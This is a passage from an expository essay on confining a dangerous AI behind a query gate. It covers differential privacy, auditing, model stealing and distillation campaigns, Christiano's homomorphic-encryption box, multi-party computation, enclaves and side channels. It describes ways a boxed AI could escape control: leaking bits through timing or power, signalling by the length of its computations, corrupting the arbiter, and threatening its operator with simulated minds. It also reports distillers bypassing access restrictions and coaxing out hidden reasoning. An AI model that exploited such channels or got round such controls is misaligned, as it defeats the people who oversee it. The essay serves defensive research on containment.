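Nobody can ask 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ questions, but Dinur and Nissim's main theorem covers users with realistic computing power. If the errors in the answers are much smaller than √n, roughly n(log n)² questions about random sets are enough to reconstruct almost the whole database. The user applies linear programming to find values between 0 and 1 that fit all the answers, then rounds each to 0 or 1. Cynthia Dwork and Sergey Yekhanin later reduced the number of questions to about n.

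The threshold is √n because a candidate list's errors partly cancel when counted over a random set. Suppose a list is wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 controllers, half of them in each direction. A random set contains about half of the wrong entries, and after cancellation the list's count typically differs from the true one by about √1000 ÷ 2, or 16. If the gate's errors never exceed 5, any difference above 10 exposes the list as wrong, and about half of all random questions produce a difference that large. If the gate's errors are around 100, which is √10,000, they hide the difference.

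For 10,000 controllers, then, a gate that answers unlimited counting questions must make errors at least on the order of 100. The company might accept errors that large in a national total, but they would make answers about a district with 60 controllers useless.

### Query limits

Limiting the number of questions is the most direct defence. The counting argument that bounds the AI's influence also bounds what users learn, because k yes-or-no answers can separate at most 2ᵏ classes. If a million classes are equally likely and the gate gives only ten answers, a user who then guesses the class has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

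This guarantee holds however clever the user is. But it depends on how many solutions seemed plausible beforehand, and the user knows the specification, which may rule out most of them. It also protects only the complete solution. A single answer revealing that all the vulnerable controllers are in one district could be as useful to an attacker as most of the list. The limit on questions also restricts honest users.

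### Noise with a budget

Differential privacy is a way to choose the size of the errors and to keep account of their combined protection. Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Take any two lists L and L′ that differ in one controller, and any set S of possible answers. The gate's answers are differentially private with parameter ε if

Pr[answer in S, given L] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer in S, given L′].

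A small ε means the answers would look nearly the same whether or not controller 417 was vulnerable. One controller changes a count by at most 1, so the gate can achieve this for a count by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the average error is 10.

Suppose an attacker thinks controller 417 has a 50% chance of being vulnerable, and that information about the other controllers wouldn't change his estimate. The answers can then raise his estimate to at most 52.5% if ε is 0.1, 73% if ε is 1, and 99.995% if ε is 10.

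The losses add up across answers, so a hundred answers with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 10, which guarantees almost nothing. The operator therefore sets a total budget for ε and stops answering when users have used it up. If the budget is 1 and the gate must answer 100 questions, each answer gets an ε of 0.01, and the average error rises to 100.

Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010 that the total grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of answers, if the operator accepts a tiny probability δ that the guarantee fails. For 10,000 answers with ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total of 100, but their formula gives about 6.3 when δ is one in a million. The average error in this example is √10,000, or 100, which is the same size as Dinur and Nissim's threshold.

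Organisations that publish statistics sometimes accept large privacy budgets to keep their figures useful. The US Census Bureau used a total ε of 19.61 for the 2020 population and housing counts that states use to draw voting districts. The factor e^19.61 is over 300 million, so the formal worst-case guarantee is very weak, although a real attacker may learn much less than it allows. The bureau adopted differential privacy after an internal test in which it used its 2010 tables to reconstruct records that exactly matched 46% of the population on location, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper replied that chance could explain most such matches.

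Differential privacy has a more basic weakness when the solution is dangerous, because it protects one entry at a time. If two lists differ in m entries, the guarantee between them weakens from ε to mε. Suppose the vulnerable controllers are nearly all of the 3,000 that one manufacturer supplied. A query for the number of vulnerable controllers from that manufacturer might return 2,991, with an average error of 10. The answer reveals little about controller 417 beyond the general pattern, but an attacker can use it to work out where to look for the flaw. Statisticians want differential privacy to reveal such patterns, but in a weapon design or an attack on encryption, the pattern is usually what the operator needs to hide.

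### Refusing the revealing question

With query auditing, the gate gives exact answers but keeps a record and refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal an entry. Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim (2005) showed in *Simulatable Auditing* how the refusals themselves can reveal entries.

Suppose each of three controllers has a secret severity score. A user asks for the total and gets 15. She then asks for the highest score, and the gate refuses. If the scores were not all equal, the gate would have answered, because the highest score would not reveal which controller had which score. She can therefore infer from the refusal that all three scores are 5.

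Kenthapadi and colleagues' remedy is for the gate to decide whether to refuse without looking at the true answer. It refuses if even one possible answer, consistent with the earlier ones, would reveal an entry. In the example, it would refuse to give the highest score after the total, whatever the scores were. The user could have predicted the refusal, so she learns nothing from it. The gate's rule for judging proofs of invariance follows the same principle.

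This denies users many harmless answers and can require a lot of computation. Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved in 2000 that deciding whether a collection of exact counts determines any yes-or-no entry is intractable in general. Auditing of this kind also only stops users from becoming certain of an entry, so a user might still become 99% sure of one. The gate has to read the questions to audit them, so it cannot audit lookups that symmetric PIR hides from it.

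### Many accounts, one user

All these defences fail if the gate applies them to each user separately and one person can pose as many users. If every account gets ten yes-or-no answers, two accounts are enough to identify one solution among a million. Adding noise with ε = 0.1 gives each answer an average error of 10, but averaging the answers of 20,000 accounts that ask the same question and receive independent noise gives the count to within about 0.1. An auditor that keeps a separate record for each account would let one account ask about 500 controllers and another about 499 of them.

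Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network of this size, run by a service that resold access to Claude models and managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The service mixed suspicious requests with those of unrelated customers and replaced banned accounts with new ones. If a gate gave ten bits to each of 20,000 accounts, their owner would have 25 kilobytes, 20 times the size of the entire list of vulnerable controllers.

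Giving the same stored answer to everyone who repeats a question stops users from averaging different answers, but only if the gate detects the repetition. Users can phrase one question in many ways, and no general procedure can identify them all. The safe option is a single budget and one shared record for all users, but one greedy or hostile user can then use up the budget for everybody. Checking identities makes separate budgets safer, though it does not stop real people from pooling their answers.

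### Handing over a scrambled program

An operator might try to do without the box by publishing the solution as an obfuscated program, which people can run but not understand. Ideally, anyone with the program could learn only what they could learn by submitting inputs to a gate and reading the outputs. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method achieves this for every program.

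The counterexample uses two long random strings, a password and a reply. Program C returns the reply when given the password, and 0 for every other input. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on the password for a limited time, and returns 1 if that program outputs the reply.

A user who holds both programs can enter C into D and get 1. If someone had replaced C with a program that always returns 0, she would get 0. Scrambling C doesn't change the result, because D tests only what C does. A user with only oracle access cannot run this test, because she has no copy of C to enter into D and practically no chance of guessing the password or writing a program that gives the right reply. To her, C and the program that always returns 0 look the same. Barak and colleagues combined C and D into one program, so any working copy of it reveals something that queries would not.

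The theorem does not rule out obfuscating particular kinds of program. For example, researchers have found ways to hide a password inside a program that checks it. But an operator who publishes any program gives up every other control, because anyone with a copy can run it as often as they like, without added noise, refusals or a shared limit on queries.

A weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, makes two programs of equal size look alike if they always give the same outputs. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai (2021) showed how to build it from well-studied cryptographic assumptions, though their construction is far too slow for most real programs. If the gate obfuscated the AI's program this way, nobody with realistic computing power could tell which of several equivalent programs the AI had chosen, which is the guarantee Dalrymple wanted. They might still be able to learn the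 method that those programs share.

### Copying commercial models

Companies that sell access to AI models without releasing them have run the largest real test of query-only access. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2016) attacked services that let customers train simple models and charge others to use them. Logistic regression, a common type of model, computes a linear score from d inputs and converts it into a probability p. Since ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) gives back the score, d + 1 answers are enough to reconstruct the model. They copied a model that recognises handwritten digits from Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The attacks required more queries when only the final category was released, but they still worked.

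Users can learn parts of a large language model's structure from its outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models for under $20. That layer turns a list of h internal numbers into scores for tens of thousands of tokens, so the scores varied in only h independent directions, however many prompts the researchers tried. Counting those directions gave h, which was 1,024 for one model and 2,048 for the other. The attack recovered the layer only up to a change of coordinates, because different coordinates produce the same outputs.

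Most people who want a rival model do not need its weights, because they can use distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers and training another model, the student, to produce similar ones. Early results were mixed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the students' answers, but closer tests found that the students had copied ChatGPT's style and gained little ability on tasks the collected answers did not cover.

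Student models with more background knowledge can make better use of a few examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

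### The distillation disputes of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI began complaining publicly about distillation in early 2025. A year later, according to Just Security, it told a US House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

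The alleged volumes grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed these exchanges to Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
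| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

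The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that these companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. The agencies' recommendations include subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, a targeted form of noise. They also report that distillers check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

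China rejected the accusations. Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's AI progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) add in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory offered no evidence, and that the ministry had earlier accused many US companies of distilling Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that in private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

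Outsiders cannot verify the volumes, because Anthropic based its attributions on account records and other data that it holds. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. The advisory has at least one problem with dates, as it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when US officials made similar claims about Kimi K3 in July, several researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and some credited the model's technical innovations.

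Accounts differ on how much the harvested answers helped. In an April memorandum, the White House said that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026) but do not replicate the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). In November, two House committees found in a joint investigation that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

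Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because safeguards against distillation (training a model on another model's answers) had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that the answers were valuable and that defences can slow a determined user. Z.AI still released a smaller model that month and says it matches much larger ones.

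### A general model and a single solution

A general model is especially hard to protect because the answers customers pay for are also good training examples for other models. Refusing to discuss dangerous subjects may not be enough. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation, or training a student model on another model's answers, can help the student gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over. A gate that answers only fixed questions about one stored solution does not expose this general ability.

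Anthropic also tried to hide Claude's written reasoning. Claude's replies contained a coded reference in place of the reasoning, which the system could use to look it up later in the conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another company tested more than 12,000 differently worded requests for the hidden reasoning. Most failed, but it used the few that worked in a larger campaign. The reasoning was vulnerable because the model that could read it also answered free-form requests. In query-only access, trusted code reads the solution, and a forbidden question goes unanswered however it is worded.

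The distillation campaigns do not show how many answers it takes to copy one narrow solution. A student model is useful even if it makes more mistakes than its teacher, but a quantum circuit with a few wrong operations may not work at all. But a narrow solution can also be tiny. A gate that gave one bit in each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would have released 19 megabytes, three times the size of a table covering every pair of committees in the 10,000-committee timetable.

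The operator of a box can also impose limits too strict for a seller of general models to stay in business. Suppose the box holds a random 256-bit key that the AI has recovered, and the gate gives at most 60 one-bit answers in total across all users. Someone who controls every account would still be left with about 2¹⁹⁶ possible keys.

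## Building the box: encryption, trusted hardware and side channels

The guarantees described so far hold for an ideal machine, on which the gate runs exactly as written and nothing leaves the box except through the gate. On a real machine, the operator has to trust the gate's code, the hardware it runs on and the people who hold its keys. A bug in the gate could release the stored solution, a processor could leak data through its power use, and an employee with the right key could read an answer that the gate had rejected. Proofs such as those for the seL4 kernel remove much of the doubt about software, but they assume correct hardware and do not cover leaks through timing.

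Encryption can reduce the need to trust the hardware. If the AI runs in encrypted form, the computer handles only random-looking numbers.

### Calculating with encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) extends the method behind many single-server PIR schemes to any calculation on encrypted data. Craig Gentry described the first such scheme in 2009. A toy version of a later scheme, which encrypts bits as whole numbers, shows the principle.

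The secret key is an odd number, say 1,001. To encrypt a bit, the user adds it to a small random even number and a random multiple of the key. To encrypt a 1, she adds 6 and 57 × 1,001 to it, which gives 57,064. To encrypt another 1, she adds 4 and 83 × 1,001, which gives 83,088. To decrypt a number, she divides it by the key and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. The remainders are 7 and 5, both odd, so both bits are 1.

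A computer that does not have the key can still combine the two numbers:

- Their sum, 140,152, leaves a remainder of 12. This is even, so it decrypts to 0, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two 1s.
- Their product leaves a remainder of 7 × 5 = 35. This is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the AND of two 1s.

XOR, AND and the constant 1 are enough to build any digital circuit, so a computer can run any program this way. The user can encrypt the program as well, because a program is data for an interpreter.

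The random even numbers are noise that hides the bits, and multiplication makes the noise grow. Squaring the product turns the remainder of 35 into 1,225, which is larger than the key, 1,001. Dividing by the key then leaves 224, an even number, so the result decrypts to 0 when it should be 1. Gentry's remedy, called bootstrapping, runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with less noise.

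Bootstrapping is slow. In the system that Kanpak and Unat (2026) describe in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, it takes 0.37 seconds on an NVIDIA H100 data-centre chip, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. A number can go through 13 successive multiplications before it needs bootstrapping. Bootstrapping also requires the extra assumption that publishing a key encrypted under itself is safe.

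A computer running an encrypted program cannot determine whether a condition is true, so it has to work through both branches. Kun (2024) points out that it must also run for as long as the hardest input would require, because stopping early would reveal that the input was easier.

### Christiano's cryptographic box

Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed using FHE to hold a dangerous AI. His scheme has five steps:

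1. The operator encrypts the AI and its data, and a computer runs the AI under encryption.
2. The AI writes its result to an output that is also encrypted.
3. After some time, the operator destroys the AI.
4. An arbiter, which plays the part of the gate, tests the output under encryption. The operator decrypts one bit, pass or fail.
5. If the output passes, the operator decrypts the approved message and nothing else.

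In Christiano's main example, the output is a second AI that the arbiter can certify as friendly, and the message is whatever the second AI produces. He noted that the method also suits ordinary problems with checkable answers.

The security argument is a proof by contradiction. If the AI could affect its surroundings in a way that an observer with realistic computing power could detect, the observer could tell the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program of the same size, and so break the encryption. The argument covers the whole run, including the machine's heat and radio emissions, while the theorem on invariant queries covers only what passes through the gate.

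Commenters asked why a superintelligent AI could not corrupt the arbiter. Christiano answered that the arbiter receives only a fixed-length string of bits and can be simple enough for people to prove how it behaves. One commenter suggested using two arbiters built differently. If each had a 50% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the AI could fool both only a quarter of the time. Another replied that nobody could be confident that the flaws would be independent.

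A later commenter suggested that the AI could send Morse code by alternating long and short computations. Christiano replied that an encrypted program can't pause the computer, which performs the same operations whatever the AI is thinking. Kanpak and Unat's system works this way, with every operation fixed in advance by public information: the model's architecture, the data layout, the length of the text and the step number.

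The AI might also influence its operator without any communication channel. It could create humanlike minds inside the box and threaten to hurt them unless the operator releases it. It can't deliver the threat, but an operator who thinks of it on their own may hesitate to switch the machine off.

### Encrypted language models

Christiano guessed in 2010 that an encrypted program would run a couple of billion times slower with the cryptography of the time, and hoped that research could cut this to a factor of 100. A commenter pointed out that to hide which part of its memory a program reads, the computer has to process all of the memory at every step. They added that this would slow a neural network little, since it uses all its connections anyway. Many language models do use all their connections for each token, but some recent designs reduce computation by using only part of the network,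 and encryption would remove that reduction.

Researchers have now measured encrypted runs of Llama-3-8B, a small Meta language model with eight billion weights. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how long the model takes to process a 128-token prompt, as do Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built the open-source system Themis. *Cachemir* (2026) gives a time for writing one token, and Kanpak and Unat project a per-token time from their own measurements.

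| Source | Task | Encrypted | Ordinary, at best | Slowdown, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| You and colleagues | read 128 tokens | 94.5 s | 4.8 ms | 20,000 |
| Fan and colleagues | read 128 tokens | 366 s | 4.8 ms | 77,000 |
| Cachemir | write one token | 97 s | 7.8 ms | 12,000 |
| Kanpak and Unat | write one token | 26 min | 4.8 ms | 330,000 |

The ordinary times are estimates of how long the chip takes to read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights from memory once. Real runs take somewhat longer, so the true slowdowns are smaller. Kanpak and Unat's projection counts only bootstrapping. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token for models of up to eight billion weights.

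At Cachemir's speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 27 hours instead of about 8 seconds. An AI that needs a million tokens of reasoning to solve a problem would take three years instead of a little over two hours. More chips help, but not enough. In You et al., using eight chips instead of one cut the time to process the prompt from 94.5 to 25.3 seconds.

Cachemir has the fastest figure for writing text, but its design is the least suitable for a box. In systems like it, the key holder decrypts the model's scores, picks each token and encrypts it again, and so would read the AI's text before any gate had checked it. Kanpak and Unat's system chooses tokens under encryption, so the key holder can stay offline until the end. With GPT-2 small, a far weaker model from 2019, it takes 544 seconds per token after spending over an hour on the prompt.

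These systems protect a user's prompt from the company that runs the model, so they leave the model's weights unencrypted. Christiano's argument requires encrypting the AI as well, which would take more computing resources. Even when weights are only prepared for encrypted calculation and not encrypted themselves, they take up about 110 times as much space, or nearly two terabytes for Llama-3-8B, according to *AEGIS* (2026).

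*FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) argues that cryptographic boxing slows computation too much to arrive in time to matter. It estimates a slowdown of between a thousandfold and a millionfold, which fits the later measurements. Even several hardware breakthroughs would, by its estimate, leave a slowdown of 10 to 100 times, which probably no company would accept. A comment on *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption* likewise calls a tenfold slowdown hard to accept and predicts that developers will use simpler protection against side channels. Christiano later wrote that he still thought the cryptography was sound but no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

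### Three computers instead of one key

Lysandre Terrisse's *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) proposed a box that would stay secure even against unlimited computing power. The plan relied on a quantum computer and an encryption scheme by Min Liang. Terrisse dropped it after finding that people running an encrypted program could learn hidden bits by watching whether certain operations changed the encrypted data.

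*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, 2026) replaces it with secure multi-party computation, which two groups discovered independently in the 1980s. Three computers run the AI together, and none of them alone holds any information about it.

Suppose the operator wants to share the secret number 4 among several computers, using arithmetic modulo 11. She picks a random line that has the value 4 at x = 0, such as 4 + 3x, and gives each computer the line's value at a different nonzero x. She shares the number 5 in the same way, using 5 + 9x.

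| | Computer 1 (x = 1) | Computer 2 (x = 2) | Computer 3 (x = 3) | Value at x = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 + 3x | 7 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 + 9x | 3 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Sum | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Product | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

One point reveals nothing about the secret, because each possible secret matches exactly one line through that point, but two points are enough to determine the line. To add the secrets, each computer adds its own two numbers, and the results lie on a line whose value at zero is 4 + 5 = 9. To multiply them, each computer multiplies its two numbers, and the results lie on a parabola whose value at zero is 4 × 5 = 20, or 9 modulo 11. Three points are enough to determine a parabola but not the more complicated curves that further multiplications would produce, so after a multiplication the computers exchange messages that put the result back on a line without revealing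 it.

This slows a program only by a constant factor. Terrisse's demonstration ran a large pattern in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that can in principle run any program. The pattern took three times as long with protection as without it, but one machine played all three parts, so this excludes the time messages take to travel. Terrisse recommends keeping the computers at least a kilometre apart, since researchers have confirmed hidden signals from isolated machines at distances of up to 87.5 metres. A message takes at least 3.3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a billion multiplications in sequence would add at least 55 minutes. Independent multiplications can share a round of messages.

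*FHE Can't Save Us* reaches the opposite conclusion about computational overhead, estimating that multi-party computation makes a box about 100 times slower still. But its estimate is for a design that adds multi-party computation to FHE to divide control of the key, whereas Terrisse's is for a design without FHE.

The protection fails if two of the computers pool their numbers, and the simple version also assumes that all three follow the protocol. The scheme protects the computers' surroundings but not the person who reads the result, so the gate still has to check the solution inside the shared computation. Terrisse claimed little for such boxes from the start, giving the 2023 design about a 5% chance of holding a superintelligence even after thousands of cryptographers had approved it.

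### Who holds the key

A commenter on Christiano's post asked what would stop the key holder from decrypting a rejected message out of curiosity. Christiano hoped to destroy the key and leave behind one that decrypts only approved messages. He thought this was probably impossible on an ordinary computer but perhaps possible on a quantum one. Years later he said that indistinguishability obfuscation, which could hide the key inside a scrambled program, was the more natural tool but even slower.

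A simpler precaution is to split the key among several people, using the same kind of sharing as Terrisse's three computers. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes giving the pieces to custodians who watch the AI and can destroy their pieces if it misbehaves. If any three of five pieces are enough to decrypt, three custodians can conspire to release the AI or destroy their pieces to stop it for good. Requiring four pieces makes a conspiracy harder, but then losing any two locks the box forever. Commercial systems have this problem too, as *Does FHE deserve this much attention?* reports that many blockchain designs based on FHE still depend on committees to manage keys and decrypt results.

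*FHE Can't Save Us* warns that the people who control the key to a superintelligent AI would have enormous power, however good their intentions. Splitting the key among countries or institutions would spread that power but require them to cooperate.

The arbiter can also erase a rejected message before anyone decrypts it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, built something close to this for a different purpose, to stop users from tricking an encrypted language model into harmful replies. A safety test runs under encryption and produces a number g, which is 1 for a safe exchange and 0 for a harmful one. The system then computes

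g × reply + (1 − g) × refusal.

The user, who holds the key, decrypts the reply if g is 1 and a standard refusal if g is 0.

This system uses CKKS, a common encryption scheme that works with approximate numbers, so g might come out as 0.01 instead of 0. The decrypted refusal then contains a faint trace of the blocked reply, from which a user could recover the text. Min and colleagues hide the trace by adding random noise to refusals. A box would need similar noise or a scheme with exact arithmetic. The operator would also have to delete the original encrypted reply, because the key could still decrypt it.

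Approximate schemes carry another risk for query-only access. Someone who sees decrypted results alongside the encrypted data may be able to work out the key. Kanpak and Unat avoid this attack because their user never shares a decrypted result, but a box has to share its decrypted answers.

### Enclaves and attestation

Enclaves are a much faster way to protect a running program. In an enclave, the processor keeps the program's memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner cannot read it through the operating system. In remote attestation, the processor computes a hash of the code it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A remote user can check whether the machine loaded the right program by comparing this hash with that of the published gate.

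*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one such technology, says users must still trust the manufacturer, its firmware, the cryptography, and the people with physical access to the machine. It also warns that attestation identifies the code without showing that it is correct. Attestation would have confirmed that Google's circuit checker was the published program, but it would not have revealed the program's bugs.

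Enclaves are better suited to running the gate than to running the AI. An enclave keeps outsiders from inspecting a program, but the program can still send messages out over the network or by varying its power consumption, which a box for an AI has to prevent. An operator could run the gate in an enclave and confine the AI by other means.

Several proposals would use protected environments to give people limited access to models or private data. In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, Schneier (2025) presents a paper by Shumailov and colleagues, who propose using a capable model as the trusted intermediary for people with private data, because cryptographic methods cannot yet handle large and complex applications. *Auditor in a Box* offers tools for outside auditors, with a working demonstration. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) addresses how to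 verify where a model's output came from. An operator could similarly let outsiders query a secret solution through an attested gate. Shumailov and colleagues' approach would not work for the boxed AI itself, because it relies on trusting the model.

Physical attacks have weakened the case for enclaves. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker places a device between a computer's memory and its socket. Both work because current enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, a flaw that only new hardware can fix. Manufacturers generally exclude physical attacks from their enclaves' guarantees, and *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that they should include them. Other published attacks on Intel's enclaves use timing or remote measurements of power consumption.

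A guarded data centre makes physical attacks much harder, but only for outsiders. The airline that wants proof of a hidden crew timetable distrusts the company that found the timetable. If that company also owns the machine, attestation is weakest against the party the airline is worried about. Moving the gate to a third party's data centre would help.

### Time, power, memory and silence

A side channel is any effect of a computation, other than its intended output, that carries information. The simplest is response time. Suppose the gate replies as soon as it has finished looking up an answer, and the AI has arranged its solution so that some lookups take longer than others. If the user can distinguish 1,024 response times, perhaps one for each millisecond in about a second, every answer can carry an extra

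log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

The response time could add 10 bits to the single bit in a yes-or-no answer. Those 10 bits would use up five days of Dalrymple's allowance of two bits a day, and a hundred answers could carry up to 1,000 extra bits.

Under the fixed-delay rule, which Christiano used for his yes-or-no questions, the gate always replies after a time that the operator set in advance. With only one possible response time, the timing channel carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits, but every query takes as long as the slowest. As a compromise, the gate could reply only after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 seconds. These 11 possible times carry at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits, and a query that takes over a second waits at most twice as long as necessary.

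Random delays are a poor substitute because users can average them out. If the AI can change the response time by 10 milliseconds and the gate adds random delays that typically vary by 100 milliseconds, the average of 400 replies is accurate to about 5 milliseconds, which is enough to reveal most such changes.

A crash or a missed deadline gives a yes-or-no query a third outcome, which raises the most information it can reveal from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits. If the list of permitted queries is short enough, the gate can run all of them before accepting a solution and reject any solution that causes a failure. The AI then has one chance per solution to signal by failing, instead of one per query.

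Memory and power use need similar precautions. The gate can reserve the same amount of memory for every solution, so that other programs on the machine cannot detect how much a particular solution needs. The AI can vary its power use most while searching for a solution. The operator can therefore run the AI on a separate electricity supply, away from other equipment, and switch the AI off before the first query.

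FHE deals with most of these channels at once. In Kanpak and Unat's system, the memory addresses and the sequence of operations depend only on public information. The machine that uses the secret key lacks this protection. Christiano warned that it might leak the key through radiation, so it should be kept well away from the machine that runs the AI.

### If the cryptography fails

FHE has only computational security, meaning it relies on attackers being unable to solve certain problems in a realistic time. Most schemes use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and a proof would also settle the open question of whether P = NP. Unconditional security holds even against unlimited computing power, though it still depends on physical conditions.

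| Protection | Secure against unlimited computing power? | What else it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invariant queries and leakage bounds | yes | a correct gate and no side channels |
| PIR with two servers | yes | servers that do not compare queries |
| Terrisse's three computers | yes | computers that do not pool their numbers |
| PIR with one server, FHE | no | a key that stays secret |
| Enclaves | no | an honest manufacturer and no physical tampering |

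Confidence in a computational assumption can change quickly. In August 2026, the respected cryptographer Daniel Simon released a draft of a fast quantum algorithm that, if correct, would have undermined common FHE schemes and some of the newer encryption standards. fprox (2026), in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, reports that others had found critical errors in it within about ten days.

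AI is also making such searches easier. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) discusses two attacks by Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, one on the HAWK signature scheme and one on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Olejnik describes finding a published construction whose protective noise disappears under certain conditions, which lets anyone compute the secret key from the public one. OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the algorithms affected by the weaknesses they announced in December, so outsiders cannot tell whether any form of FHE is affected.

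Breaking the encryption would not automatically free the AI, but it would let anyone who had kept a copy of the encrypted run read everything in it, including a dangerous solution or a message that the arbiter had rejected. This is a more direct danger than the AI escaping, so the operator should delete the encrypted data as soon as the gate has finished with it. One commenter on Christiano's post suggested that the AI could look for messages whose encrypted forms contain a pattern of its choosing. Christiano answered that encryption uses random numbers that the AI never sees, so the AI cannot predict what its encrypted data will look like.

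Christiano argued that if the encryption turned out to be weak, the operator would have lost only a little time. That is true if she would have run the AI anyway. If she runs a more dangerous AI because she trusts the encryption, its failure could do far more harm. She can limit this risk by keeping the encrypted AI on an isolated machine, as she would an unencrypted one.

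## Tasks that can and cannot be done through queries

Query-only access works for a task only if someone can write a specification for it and users can get what they need from permitted questions. The five tasks below vary in how well they meet these conditions.

| Task | Specification | Freedom it leaves the AI | Useful queries | Does use reveal the solution? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proving a theorem | the theorem's statement | only whether to answer | "is it true?" | no |
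| Running a power grid | costs and limits in a model of the grid | none with one optimum, many bits with ties | "next action please" | yes, as the grid runs |
| Writing software | complete for some programs, partial for most | from none to almost unlimited | the output for a given input | the behaviour but not the code |
| Designing a drug | mostly laboratory and clinical tests | large | almost none | yes |
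| Giving advice or writing | none | almost unlimited | a choice from a fixed list | yes |

### Mathematical proof

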